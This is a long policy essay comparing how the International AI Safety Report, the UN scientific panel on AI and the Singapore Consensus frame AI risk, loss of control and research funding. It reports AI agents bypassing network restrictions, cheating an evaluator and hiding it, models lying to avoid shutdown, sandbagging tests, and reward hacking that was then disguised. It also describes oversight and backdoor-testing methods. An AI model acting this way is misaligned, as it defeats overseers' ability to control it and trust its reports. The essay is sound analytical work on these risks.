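| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the authors | Britain chose the chair, who leads more than 30 writers | The Secretary-General proposed 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them |
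| What governments do | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who give "technical feedback only" | Nothing further, and members promise not to take their instructions |
| Who pays | Britain, at least in part | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who has the last word | The chair and the writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Subject | "Emerging risks" from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
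| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, jointly run the safety report's secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The countries that nominated advisers include China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also comment on drafts, as do about 30 civil society groups.

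Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the safety report, although the same disclaimer warns that the report does not necessarily represent his views. Its writers disagree with one another. One of them, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, has warned that people could gradually lose their influence over society as machines take over their roles. Another, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, regards AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly.

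The Panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. UN officials run the secretariat, and nine people from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, but the drafting staff answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

In late September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The ties are awkward for a body that Secretary-General António Guterres had introduced as "fully independent", but they do not show that anyone softened the Panel's wording. Four days before the article appeared, the Panel had published a brief critical of OpenAI.

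At the launch in July, Ressa explained how 40 people had agreed on a text in about six weeks. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, she said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Although the text was negotiated, its summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The UN's first AI resolution, in 2024, contained no warning that strong.

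### Where each report puts the risk

Both editions of the safety report sort risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, which in the first edition also included unreliability and bias. According to the summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), the systemic group covered jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

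The second edition keeps the three groups but drops bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, and it no longer gives the research gap or market concentration its own section. Unreliability and loss of control are the only malfunctions left, and the eight-page section on loss of control is longer than the section on any other risk.

Bengio and colleagues justify the change by citing the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. They leave broader concerns such as fairness to other assessments, including the UN panel's. British officials had used much the same argument to keep bias off the agenda at Bletchley. The argument is stronger now because the UN panel reports to a dialogue that every UN member can attend.

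Not everyone was satisfied with the narrower scope. At a session in New Delhi, Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and one of the report's senior advisers, asked for attention to systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, brought the development agenda into his foreword. He tied safety to inclusion and called "fair access to compute and data" essential, although the report has no section on either.

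The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organises its findings by domain, such as economics, security or human rights, and discusses benefits and harms together. It covers bias under the right to non-discrimination and again in a list of alignment risks, along with deception, sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users) and loss of control. British officials suggested classing discrimination as an alignment problem in October 2023, but the Bletchley governments did not take up the idea. The Panel has now classed bias this way, a few months after the safety report stopped covering it.

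The Panel's report gives development much more space than the safety report does. The Panel's members argue that countries need both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. They use "sovereignty" in the sense Arthur Mensch of Mistral gave it in New Delhi, noting that a country running a downloadable model can keep its sensitive data at home and that the producer cannot revoke access.

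### Irrecoverable or merely unreliable

In both editions of the safety report, loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The 2025 edition calls such scenarios hypothetical and distinguishes an active kind, in which systems undermine human control, from a passive kind, in which people stop exercising it. The British discussion paper of 2023 had made almost the same distinction.

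In 2026 the writers still thought that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but they reported changes that made them less comfortable. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could release a model without knowing it had a dangerous ability.

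The UN panel used the term in July 2026 without defining it. In a paragraph headed "Loss of control", the members warn that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately deal with a model that pretends to be aligned or hides its abilities. The paragraph cites no sources, which is surprising given what Ressa said about contested findings.

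Elsewhere in the report, the members cite laboratory cases in which systems lied or broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and research on models that recognise tests or deliberately do badly on them. They also cite a report that developers use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. They are concerned that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer keep up with the systems they are trying to control.

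The members support the statement that reliable methods of keeping control "remain underdeveloped" by citing a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", the property of a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit, published the paper when governments had little interest in the subject. A 2015 paper cannot show what researchers still lacked in 2026, but the citation does show that an idea from the early alignment community has reached a UN document with very little change.

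In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a definition of loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, the press release for its brief. Under this definition, people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts by itself.

The word "reliably" makes the Panel's threshold for loss of control much lower than the safety report's. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and engineers stop it a week later because one of them happens to notice an unusual bill. They lost control by the Panel's definition, because they could not count on such luck again, but not by the safety report's, because they had a way to regain control and used it. The different thresholds explain how a minister can read in one document that loss of control is beyond current systems and in the other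 that its ingredients have already come together. The Panel seems aware of the difference, and uses "severe loss of control" for the outcome it does not try to predict.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* checks incidents against a list of risk indicators instead of setting a threshold for loss of control. One indicator is unauthorised resource acquisition, when a system obtains access or computing power that nobody gave it. Another is goal misgeneralisation, when a system learns a different goal in training from the one its developers intended. This approach is useful for incident reports because an analyst can record such signs without deciding whether anyone has lost control. A rule that takes effect when control is lost still needs a definition of loss of control.

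### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concerns events between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the UN's summary, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, without a human directing the individual steps. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

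Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result when a system has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it, and operates in an environment that does not prevent it. He said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In 2023 British officials had judged that AI systems still lacked the capability. Companies can do most about the environment, since they decide what an agent can reach and who monitors it.

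The Panel separates the events listed above from the possibility that the same mechanisms, in more capable agents, lead to something people cannot stop. The members do not give a probability or a date for this, and they do not find the uncertainty reassuring. In their view, the fact that people stopped these agents does not prove they will be able to stop more capable ones.

The Panel's members draw two lessons from the incident. The first, for which the evidence is much stronger, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second, which the members call "more insidious and grave", is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. To establish this, an investigator has to work out why an agent acted as it did, as well as what it did. The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies,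 wider research and an investigation by METR. The Institute for Security and Technology had pointed out that METR's review would be short, limited to specific questions and would not look for root causes.

The members also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the principle behind the UN Security Council, whose member states act together against threats to peace. Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. The General Assembly has barred the Panel from studying military AI, but the Panel's members evidently still use the language of security.

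### Misalignment or negligence

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel drew the wrong lesson. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a scientific panel. According to the paper, the agents behaved predictably because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. The paper treats the incident as careless engineering and argues that the law already provides a remedy in corporate liability.

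Tucker and colleagues take their evidence from the brief's language. In a note, the Panel explains that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere it describes agents that "willingly" took a risk to benefit other agents, and compares an agent's written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues reply that such reasoning text shows only what is plausible given the model's training and input.

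They are right that the Panel did not keep to its own note, but it is less clear that this undermines the findings. An agent that breaks a rule and hides the fact is hard to supervise whether or not it has anything like an intention, and its supervisors need to know how often this happens. The note also attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment, which is close to what Tucker and colleagues believe.

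The real disagreement is about the remedy. Governments will look to researchers for better training methods if the problem is misalignment, and to courts and insurers if it is negligence. The Panel discusses civil liability but has reservations about how to prove causation, what counts as reasonable care and who would pay for losses too large for one firm. These are real difficulties, though courts have dealt with versions of all three in cases about medicines and industrial accidents. Tucker and colleagues' best argument is that governments could make companies liable now, without waiting for scientists to agree about extinction.

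### How much Bengio explains

Bengio leads both the Panel and the safety report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the safety report, and another member, Hoda Heidari, contributed to its first edition. The Panel cites the second edition repeatedly and lists it in its references as two separate works. It also adopted the safety report's phrase "evidence dilemma", which means that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late.

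Another UN text is not independent of Bengio either. A brief from the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, published by the United Nations University, warns that deception by AI can lead to loss of control. Bengio joined the board in 2023, and the brief's reading list includes the safety report and a paper he led on the dangers of superintelligent agents.

The order of the Panel's work also suggests Bengio's influence. In July its members listed the subjects they planned to cover in thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. Loss of control was not on the list, but it became the subject of the first brief. Bengio also has an intellectual stake in the subject, because LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, is trying to build AI that does not pursue goals of its own.

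Other facts count against this explanation. British officials were using "loss of control" before they first asked Bengio to act as chair, and a Chinese standards committee had put the idea in an official framework by September 2024. The July list was explicitly open to new subjects, and a breach at two well-known companies just before world leaders met in New York was an obvious subject to add. The other 39 members could also have objected.

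Ressa's influence on the July report is just as easy to see. She has said for years that without facts there can be no truth, without truth no trust, and without all three no "shared reality". One of the report's eight main findings is that AI "can erode the shared reality". Both co-chairs seem to have got their preferred terms into the text, as summit hosts do. Bengio's role probably explains the Panel's vocabulary, and perhaps its timing, better than it explains why 40 people accepted that control is a problem.

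### The disappearance of "human-defined objectives"

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, sees Bengio's influence in the Panel's definition of AI itself. He compares four official definitions and argues that they gradually leave out the people who build AI systems.

| Text | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
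| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN panel, July 2026 | none | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The four texts support Salvaggio's main point. The phrase "human-defined" disappeared in 2023 and did not return, and the Panel dropped objectives altogether. It instead describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio is also right that the wording did not change steadily in one direction, since the EU restored "designed to operate" after the OECD had removed it.

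His explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because the OECD made the most important change on 8 November 2023, nearly two years before the General Assembly created the Panel. Still, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who is worried about loss of control and is a convenor of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, co-wrote the OECD's public explanation of the new definition. According to that explanation, a programmer may write an objective directly into a system, but an objective can also be implicit in a set of rules or in what the system learns from data.

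This is a sound technical reason. Nobody writes down all of a language model's objectives, because most of them come from training. The change also affects the argument about control. If AI by definition pursues human-defined objectives, a system with a goal that nobody gave it is not AI, and the first of Bengio's three conditions is impossible. The 2023 wording allows for it. But an implicit objective can still be someone's responsibility, and the OECD could have kept a reference to the people who choose the training data and rewards.

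The rest of the Panel's report doesn't fully support the title of Salvaggio's article. Salvaggio himself quotes the report's statement that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". The Panel also writes that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. At the launch two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio said that technology was "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules they can change.

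Some passages do have the fault he describes. In the section on sycophancy, the members write that chatbots "have developed" the art of flattery to prolong conversations, when they could have written that companies trained the chatbots on what users liked. The Panel's definition appears in an introductory passage that binds nobody, so the damage is limited unless lawmakers copy it, which they may well do because officials often reuse agreed language.

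### Models or the organisations around them

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had raised a related objection to the first safety report a week after its publication. He comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents involving software for decades and treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. For example, a model that sometimes invents drug doses is a nuisance in a classroom but can kill patients in a hospital where nobody checks prescriptions, and testing the model alone will not show the difference.

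Dobbe complained that the report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk and equated safety with a model's reliability. Dobbe also objected that it called harm from malfunctions "unintended", although a company that releases a product with known faults can foresee the harm. The report mentioned system safety at the start of the chapter on reducing risk, but Dobbe criticized its absence from the summary that ministers were most likely to read. Dobbe's final complaint was that the report did not explain who had decided which risks to include.

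Beyond these complaints, he concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers make a system safe by listing the ways it could cause harm and designing against each one. They cannot do this for a product that anyone may use for anything, a problem he calls the "curse of flexibility".

The safety report's team made some concessions in the second edition. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer, and one of the core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper with him on analysing hazards in AI systems. The chapter on managing risk has fifteen pages on organisational practices and twelve on technical safeguards. The writers say little more than before about who decides which risks to include. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but doesn't say who was consulted. The report still lists loss of control under malfunctions,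 a heading that suggests a faulty machine.

The UN panel moved closer to Dobbe's position. Its members state that evaluators must examine the deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users", not the model alone. They also find that AI built for a specific task is easier to govern in high-stakes settings than general-purpose AI, a milder form of his conclusion.

One substantial reply to Dobbe is that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can help an amateur make a weapon, it can do so in any organisation. Dobbe could agree and say this is a reason not to build such models, but governments have shown no sign of stopping companies from building them.

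The other reply, from the Panel's brief, is that AI agents differ from the software that system safety was developed for. An aircraft's control software can fail unexpectedly, but it does not look for gaps in the inspection schedule. The Panel asks whether safeguards will still work "once agents can understand them and plan around them". If agents can do that, good management is necessary but may not be enough, because the agents adapt to the controls. The summer's events fit both views, since some agents got around their restrictions and the restrictions were poor. A well-secured test with capable agents would be better evidence.

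Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert on the Panel, wants safety assurance to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". That would resolve most of Dobbe's complaints, but it would not settle whether anyone can list the hazards of a general-purpose model well enough to give such an assurance.

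## The Singapore Consensus: from risk terms to a list of research problems

Researchers do not yet know how to give the assurance that Qinghua Lu wants. In 2025, scientists from China, the United States and other countries agreed on a list of problems they would have to solve first, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and they revised it in July 2026. The document is not binding and provides no funding. But the scientists had to consider what a researcher could do about each risk they named, which diplomats do not have to do.

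### Who drew up the list

The Singapore government held the first meeting on 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Davies (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting, as saying that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". In *International Scientific Exchange*, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave the more practical reason that countries have limited resources for AI safety research and would get more out of them by cooperating.

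Eight people planned the document, including Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. The last four had taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The planners drafted from the first International AI Safety Report and 13 research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency. The participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the drafters kept what they took to be points of broad consensus. The organisers wanted research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable", according to SCAI's conference web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. As at a summit, whoever wrote the first draft had an advantage, and the leading companies' agendas were among its sources.

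Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed as individuals in 2025. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also contributed, but nobody from the big Chinese companies did. The second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute published in July, lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as an official from India's IT ministry. The steering committee had grown to 14 members, five of them from Chinese organisations, and all 14 worked in Canada, China, Singapore or the United States. Neither edition lists anyone from an American federal agency.

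### Three kinds of problem

The 2025 authors sorted the problems by the stage at which a researcher would tackle them:

| Part | What researchers want to know | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely a harm is, and how bad | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with real users, loss-of-control risk, secure access for outside auditors |
| Development | How to build a system that does what it should | Specification, filtering of training data, resistance to tampering, verification |
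| Control | How to watch a finished system and step in | Off-switches, records of what AI agents do, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers |

The Singapore Consensus uses "control" in the engineering sense of monitoring a system and correcting it, as a thermostat does with a boiler. It therefore places loss of control, the diplomats' subject, under risk assessment, while the methods for preventing it are spread across all three parts.

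The Singapore Consensus adopted the safety report's definition of loss of control, which treats it as irrecoverable. Nobody can test for that directly, since a successful test would be the disaster itself. The paper therefore split the risk, as the Seoul ministers had, into the abilities a system would need and its propensity to use them. These abilities include evading oversight, acquiring money or computers, and carrying out cyberattacks. To measure one such ability, a researcher could put a model on a closed network, let it run commands, and see whether it can copy itself to a second machine and start the copy. To measure propensity, the researcher could give the model an ordinary task, let it discover a plan to replace it, and count how often it tries to copy itself without being told to.

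The Singapore Consensus cites an MIT group's work on whether one safeguard, nested oversight, would hold. In nested oversight, a weaker system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. The group tries to estimate the probability that the whole chain works. If a chain had three links and each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 73% of the time. Using more links narrows the gap in ability at each one but adds more points where the chain can fail.

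Specification means defining what a system should do, precisely enough to train and test it. The Singapore Consensus describes a model that found weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. One approach to specification research is to look for ways to earn full marks under a scoring rule by doing something nobody wanted. Another is to give the system no fixed goal, so that it treats what the user wants as unknown and has to work it out.

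Verification means checking that the finished system meets its specification. The strongest form is a mathematical proof, which gives complete certainty within its assumptions, but both editions of the Singapore Consensus say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier models will behave. Researchers rely on tests instead, and must check that those tests work. One way is to train a model with a deliberate hidden fault, such as harmful behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, and see whether a safety method finds it. The Singapore Consensus compares this to giving laboratory mice a disease before trying out a treatment.

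By 2026 models were also making ordinary tests less trustworthy. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that its good behaviour was not reliable evidence of alignment. The second edition calls for tests that a model cannot tell from real use.

### Whose intent

At Bletchley, governments wrote of "alignment with human intent" without saying which humans. The Singapore Consensus quotes a common definition, in which a system's goals, values and behaviour match those intended by its "human creators or operators". For practical purposes it adopts a shorter one, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not know what goals or values a model has, if any. Neither definition mentions the intentions of people whom someone else's system is assessing, such as patients or job applicants.

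The first edition returned to this under specification, where it separated systems that serve one person from those that serve many. Serving one person is already hard because people change their minds and contradict themselves. For systems that serve many, the edition called disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggested borrowing from institutions that already manage it, such as voting. For example, a researcher might collect thousands of judgments on how a chatbot should answer a contested question, then compare which answer each voting rule would produce and who would lose under it.

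The 2026 document gave this work less space, one paragraph on "pluralistic and legal alignment", and was more sceptical about it. It warned against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing views distract from bias and unequal power in the AI industry. The critics it cites for this include Roel Dobbe, who had complained about the first safety report.

Both editions also call for specifications that respect "relevant legal frameworks", which depend on the country. A developer who wrote China's "core socialist values" into a chatbot's specification would comply with Chinese law but violate most Western ideas of free expression. Neither main report discusses such conflicts, which may be why Chinese and Western contributors could agree on the phrase.

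### The five concepts on the list

| Concept | Place in the two editions |
|---|---|
| Frontier risk | The main subject, with problems of its own such as risk thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Loss of control | A section of its own in both |
| Fairness | No problem of its own; inequality is one of many topics for studies of AI's effects |
| Development rights | Missing; the second edition mentions the distribution of benefits as something its methods do little for |
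| Sovereignty | Missing, though some hardware research would affect it |

Researchers can study fairness, and they have been measuring bias for longer than they have been measuring models' ability to help with weapons. Fairness seems to be missing from the list because of the choice of source. The 2025 Singapore Consensus matched each part of its list to the safety report's chapter on managing risk, while bias was in the chapter describing risks. By the time the list was revised, the safety report had dropped bias too.

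Of the research problems on the list, those involving language come closest to fairness. The first edition mentioned language only as a difficulty in filtering training data. The second also includes a single line calling for benchmarks of safety "across many languages". A researcher could, for example, translate dangerous requests into Thai or Tamil and check whether a model refuses them as often as it does in English.

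Singapore had good evidence that this deserved more than a line. In 2026 its safety institute brought together people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to make AI applications leak private data, in English and in regional languages. The institute reported inconsistent security and "inadequate multilingual protections". According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Abhishek Singh of India's national AI programme had similarly said that developers evaluate most models only in English.

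The research on hardware raises the issue of sovereignty without naming it. Engineers could build chips that certify who is running what on them, and how much. The 2025 Singapore Consensus added that such chips might block or halt a job that failed an authentication check. If a government bought these chips, somebody else might control which jobs could run in its data centre. Arthur Mensch of Mistral warned about this dependence in New Delhi. The 2026 document described the same research as a way to produce evidence for auditors, regulators and treaty partners without revealing trade secrets, and no longer mentioned blocking. It did not explain the change, but the new description makes the idea easier to sell to a country that imports its chips.

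### What changed in 2026

The second edition has a fourth part, on helping society withstand and recover from harm. The authors added it because prevention had not been enough, citing a growing number of incidents. Some of their warnings are much blunter than before, including one that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

They also added a guide for policymakers, which sorts the research into seven areas. These are the areas, with an example from each:

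| Policy area | One of the research problems |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tools that repair software flaws faster than attackers can use them |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Removing a model's ability to fake nude images, so that later retraining cannot restore it |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Measuring how far a chatbot reinforces a user's harmful beliefs |
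| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Retraining a model for harm before release, to see the worst it could do |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Checking the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems |

Child safety and mental health are current harms, and critics of Bletchley could count their inclusion as progress. The Singapore Consensus cites a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported somebody turning their images into sexual deepfakes within the past year. None of the seven areas covers discrimination, jobs or the gap between countries. The included harms are mostly ones that a developer can treat as incidents, with a victim and a date. Discrimination in lending or hiring is harder to treat this way because it shows up only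 when somebody compares many cases.

The first edition of the Singapore Consensus had a passage on corrigibility, one of the oldest alignment problems and the subject of the 2015 paper that the UN's scientific panel cites. The main report of 2026 no longer discusses it by name. The nearest equivalent is "interruptibility", one of ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion report that draws on developers' current practice. The main report does not explain the change, but its focus had shifted towards problems that show up in systems already in use.

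### What agreement left out

Both editions cover only technical research, not policy. The organisers were looking for what they call "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain by sharing information and give little away. Their model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information. Tegmark told Davies that companies could discuss their safety worries without sharing their "secret sauce". Export controls and the distribution of computing power offer no such shared gain, and including them would probably have left fewer Chinese or American names on the list.

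Incident reporting is the best case for this approach. Both editions call it an area of mutual interest. In September 2026 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, named it as common ground for countries with different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot to other leaders (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). There is no proof on record that the idea came from the scientists' list, but the same government had convened the scientists.

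In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI website, staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote that Southeast Asia had governance needs beyond those on the Consensus's list. Singapore addresses these through regional guides and by testing models for local languages and values. Its position resembles the British argument at Bletchley that other forums were handling bias, but it is more convincing because Singapore runs some of the programmes itself. A researcher in Nairobi or Lima who looks to the Consensus for problems to work on will still not find those programmes there.

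The restriction also affects how well the listed problems fit poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that safety proposals tend to assume working courts and data protection authorities, and that a system that is safe where its developer tested it may be unsafe elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had earlier objected to purely technical accounts of AI, arguing that society and technology shape each other. At the meeting summarised by Digital Watch, Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab is in India, said that organisations in poorer countries can spot risks that laboratory tests miss. She contributed to the 2026 edition, which acknowledges that it was drafted in English and that its contributors represent only some parts of the world.

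Those authors also doubt that a lack of research is the main obstacle. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. They consider the science of child safety fairly mature and think the main difficulty is getting developers to adopt it. They added research on why companies' internal processes leave known safeguards unused, but still left research on the laws that might change this out of scope.

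## Research money in Britain, the United States and elsewhere

The Singapore Consensus lists research problems but provides no money for work on them. That money comes from national budgets, companies and foundations, and each funder describes what it will pay for in its own words. If the wording of declarations has practical effects, they should show up in those budgets and grant calls. Britain is the best place to look because it chose the first summit's vocabulary, removed the word "safety" from its institute's name fifteen months later, and published grant calls before and after the change.

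### Money that came before the summits

Private donors funded alignment research years before diplomats used the term. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, among 37 projects on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped Stuart Russell set up a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It also became a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Markus Anderljung worked when he led the 2023 paper that defined frontier AI.

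Fairness research also received funding in 2019, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science, and Amazon committed up to $20 million to a grant programme called Fairness in AI. Ritchie and colleagues describe how British officials and legislators worried mainly about bias and other immediate harms until about 2022. In June 2023, British research councils gave £31 million to a programme called Responsible AI UK.

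The American government was also funding safety research before the Bletchley summit. In early 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy invited proposals on "safe learning-enabled systems", offering up to $20 million in grants.

The British institute's first funding also came before the declaration, so the declaration cannot explain it. Ministers announced £100 million for the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and governments endorsed the declaration in November. Shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said this was more than any other country had put into AI safety, Computer Weekly reported.

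### From Safety to Security

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from Britain's technology department, DSIT, lists four things the institute would test for: abilities that could help an attacker, harms to society such as biased outputs and discrimination, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control. It also suggests building tools to search training data for bias. This plan was wider than the agenda of the summit, whose hosts had told their guests in the same weeks that bias was best left to other forums. In February 2024 the institute published a case study in which language models gave teenagers different career advice depending on their background.

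Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. It was the organisation's fourth name in two years. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing through initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He did not mention that the challenge was small. It had opened in October 2023 with about £400,000 and had already picked its four projects.

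Ministers presented the change as a clarification. In a written statement on the UK Parliament website, Kyle described security as what the team had "always focussed on", and Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made the same argument. This fairly describes most of the institute's work, which had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems, but not the 2023 plan, which gave bias equal standing with loss of control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

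Loss of control could easily have been dropped too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a dangerous narrowing, because "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that go wrong without one. But Kyle kept the subject in his letter, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

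The institute's budget was not cut. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that it would receive £240 million. The UK government later listed the same sum in a research settlement for 2026 to 2030, or about £60 million a year.

### What the institute paid for

The institute's first grant programme was the one most closely tied to a summit. Britain announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at Seoul in May 2024, and applications closed that November, before the institute was renamed. The call used "safety" broadly. In ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, it "means safeguarding the societal systems and critical infrastructure" where companies and governments deploy AI, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. A listing by Granted AI, a grants database, adds misinformation and effects on jobs to the topics, and gives a total of £8.5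 million, with £4 million in the first phase. The first-phase figure fits the 20 awards of up to £200,000 each in AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Of the institute's three programmes, this was the most open to people who study present harms.

The next call came out nineteen days after Munich. The UK government's announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, uses "security" in nearly every paragraph and promises £5 million for work on misuse, critical systems, and human oversight of autonomous AI. In the same announcement, Hogarth still called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions "in technical AI safety".

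In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a programme dedicated to alignment research, with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* calls alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time", which is stronger language than any summit declaration has used about it.

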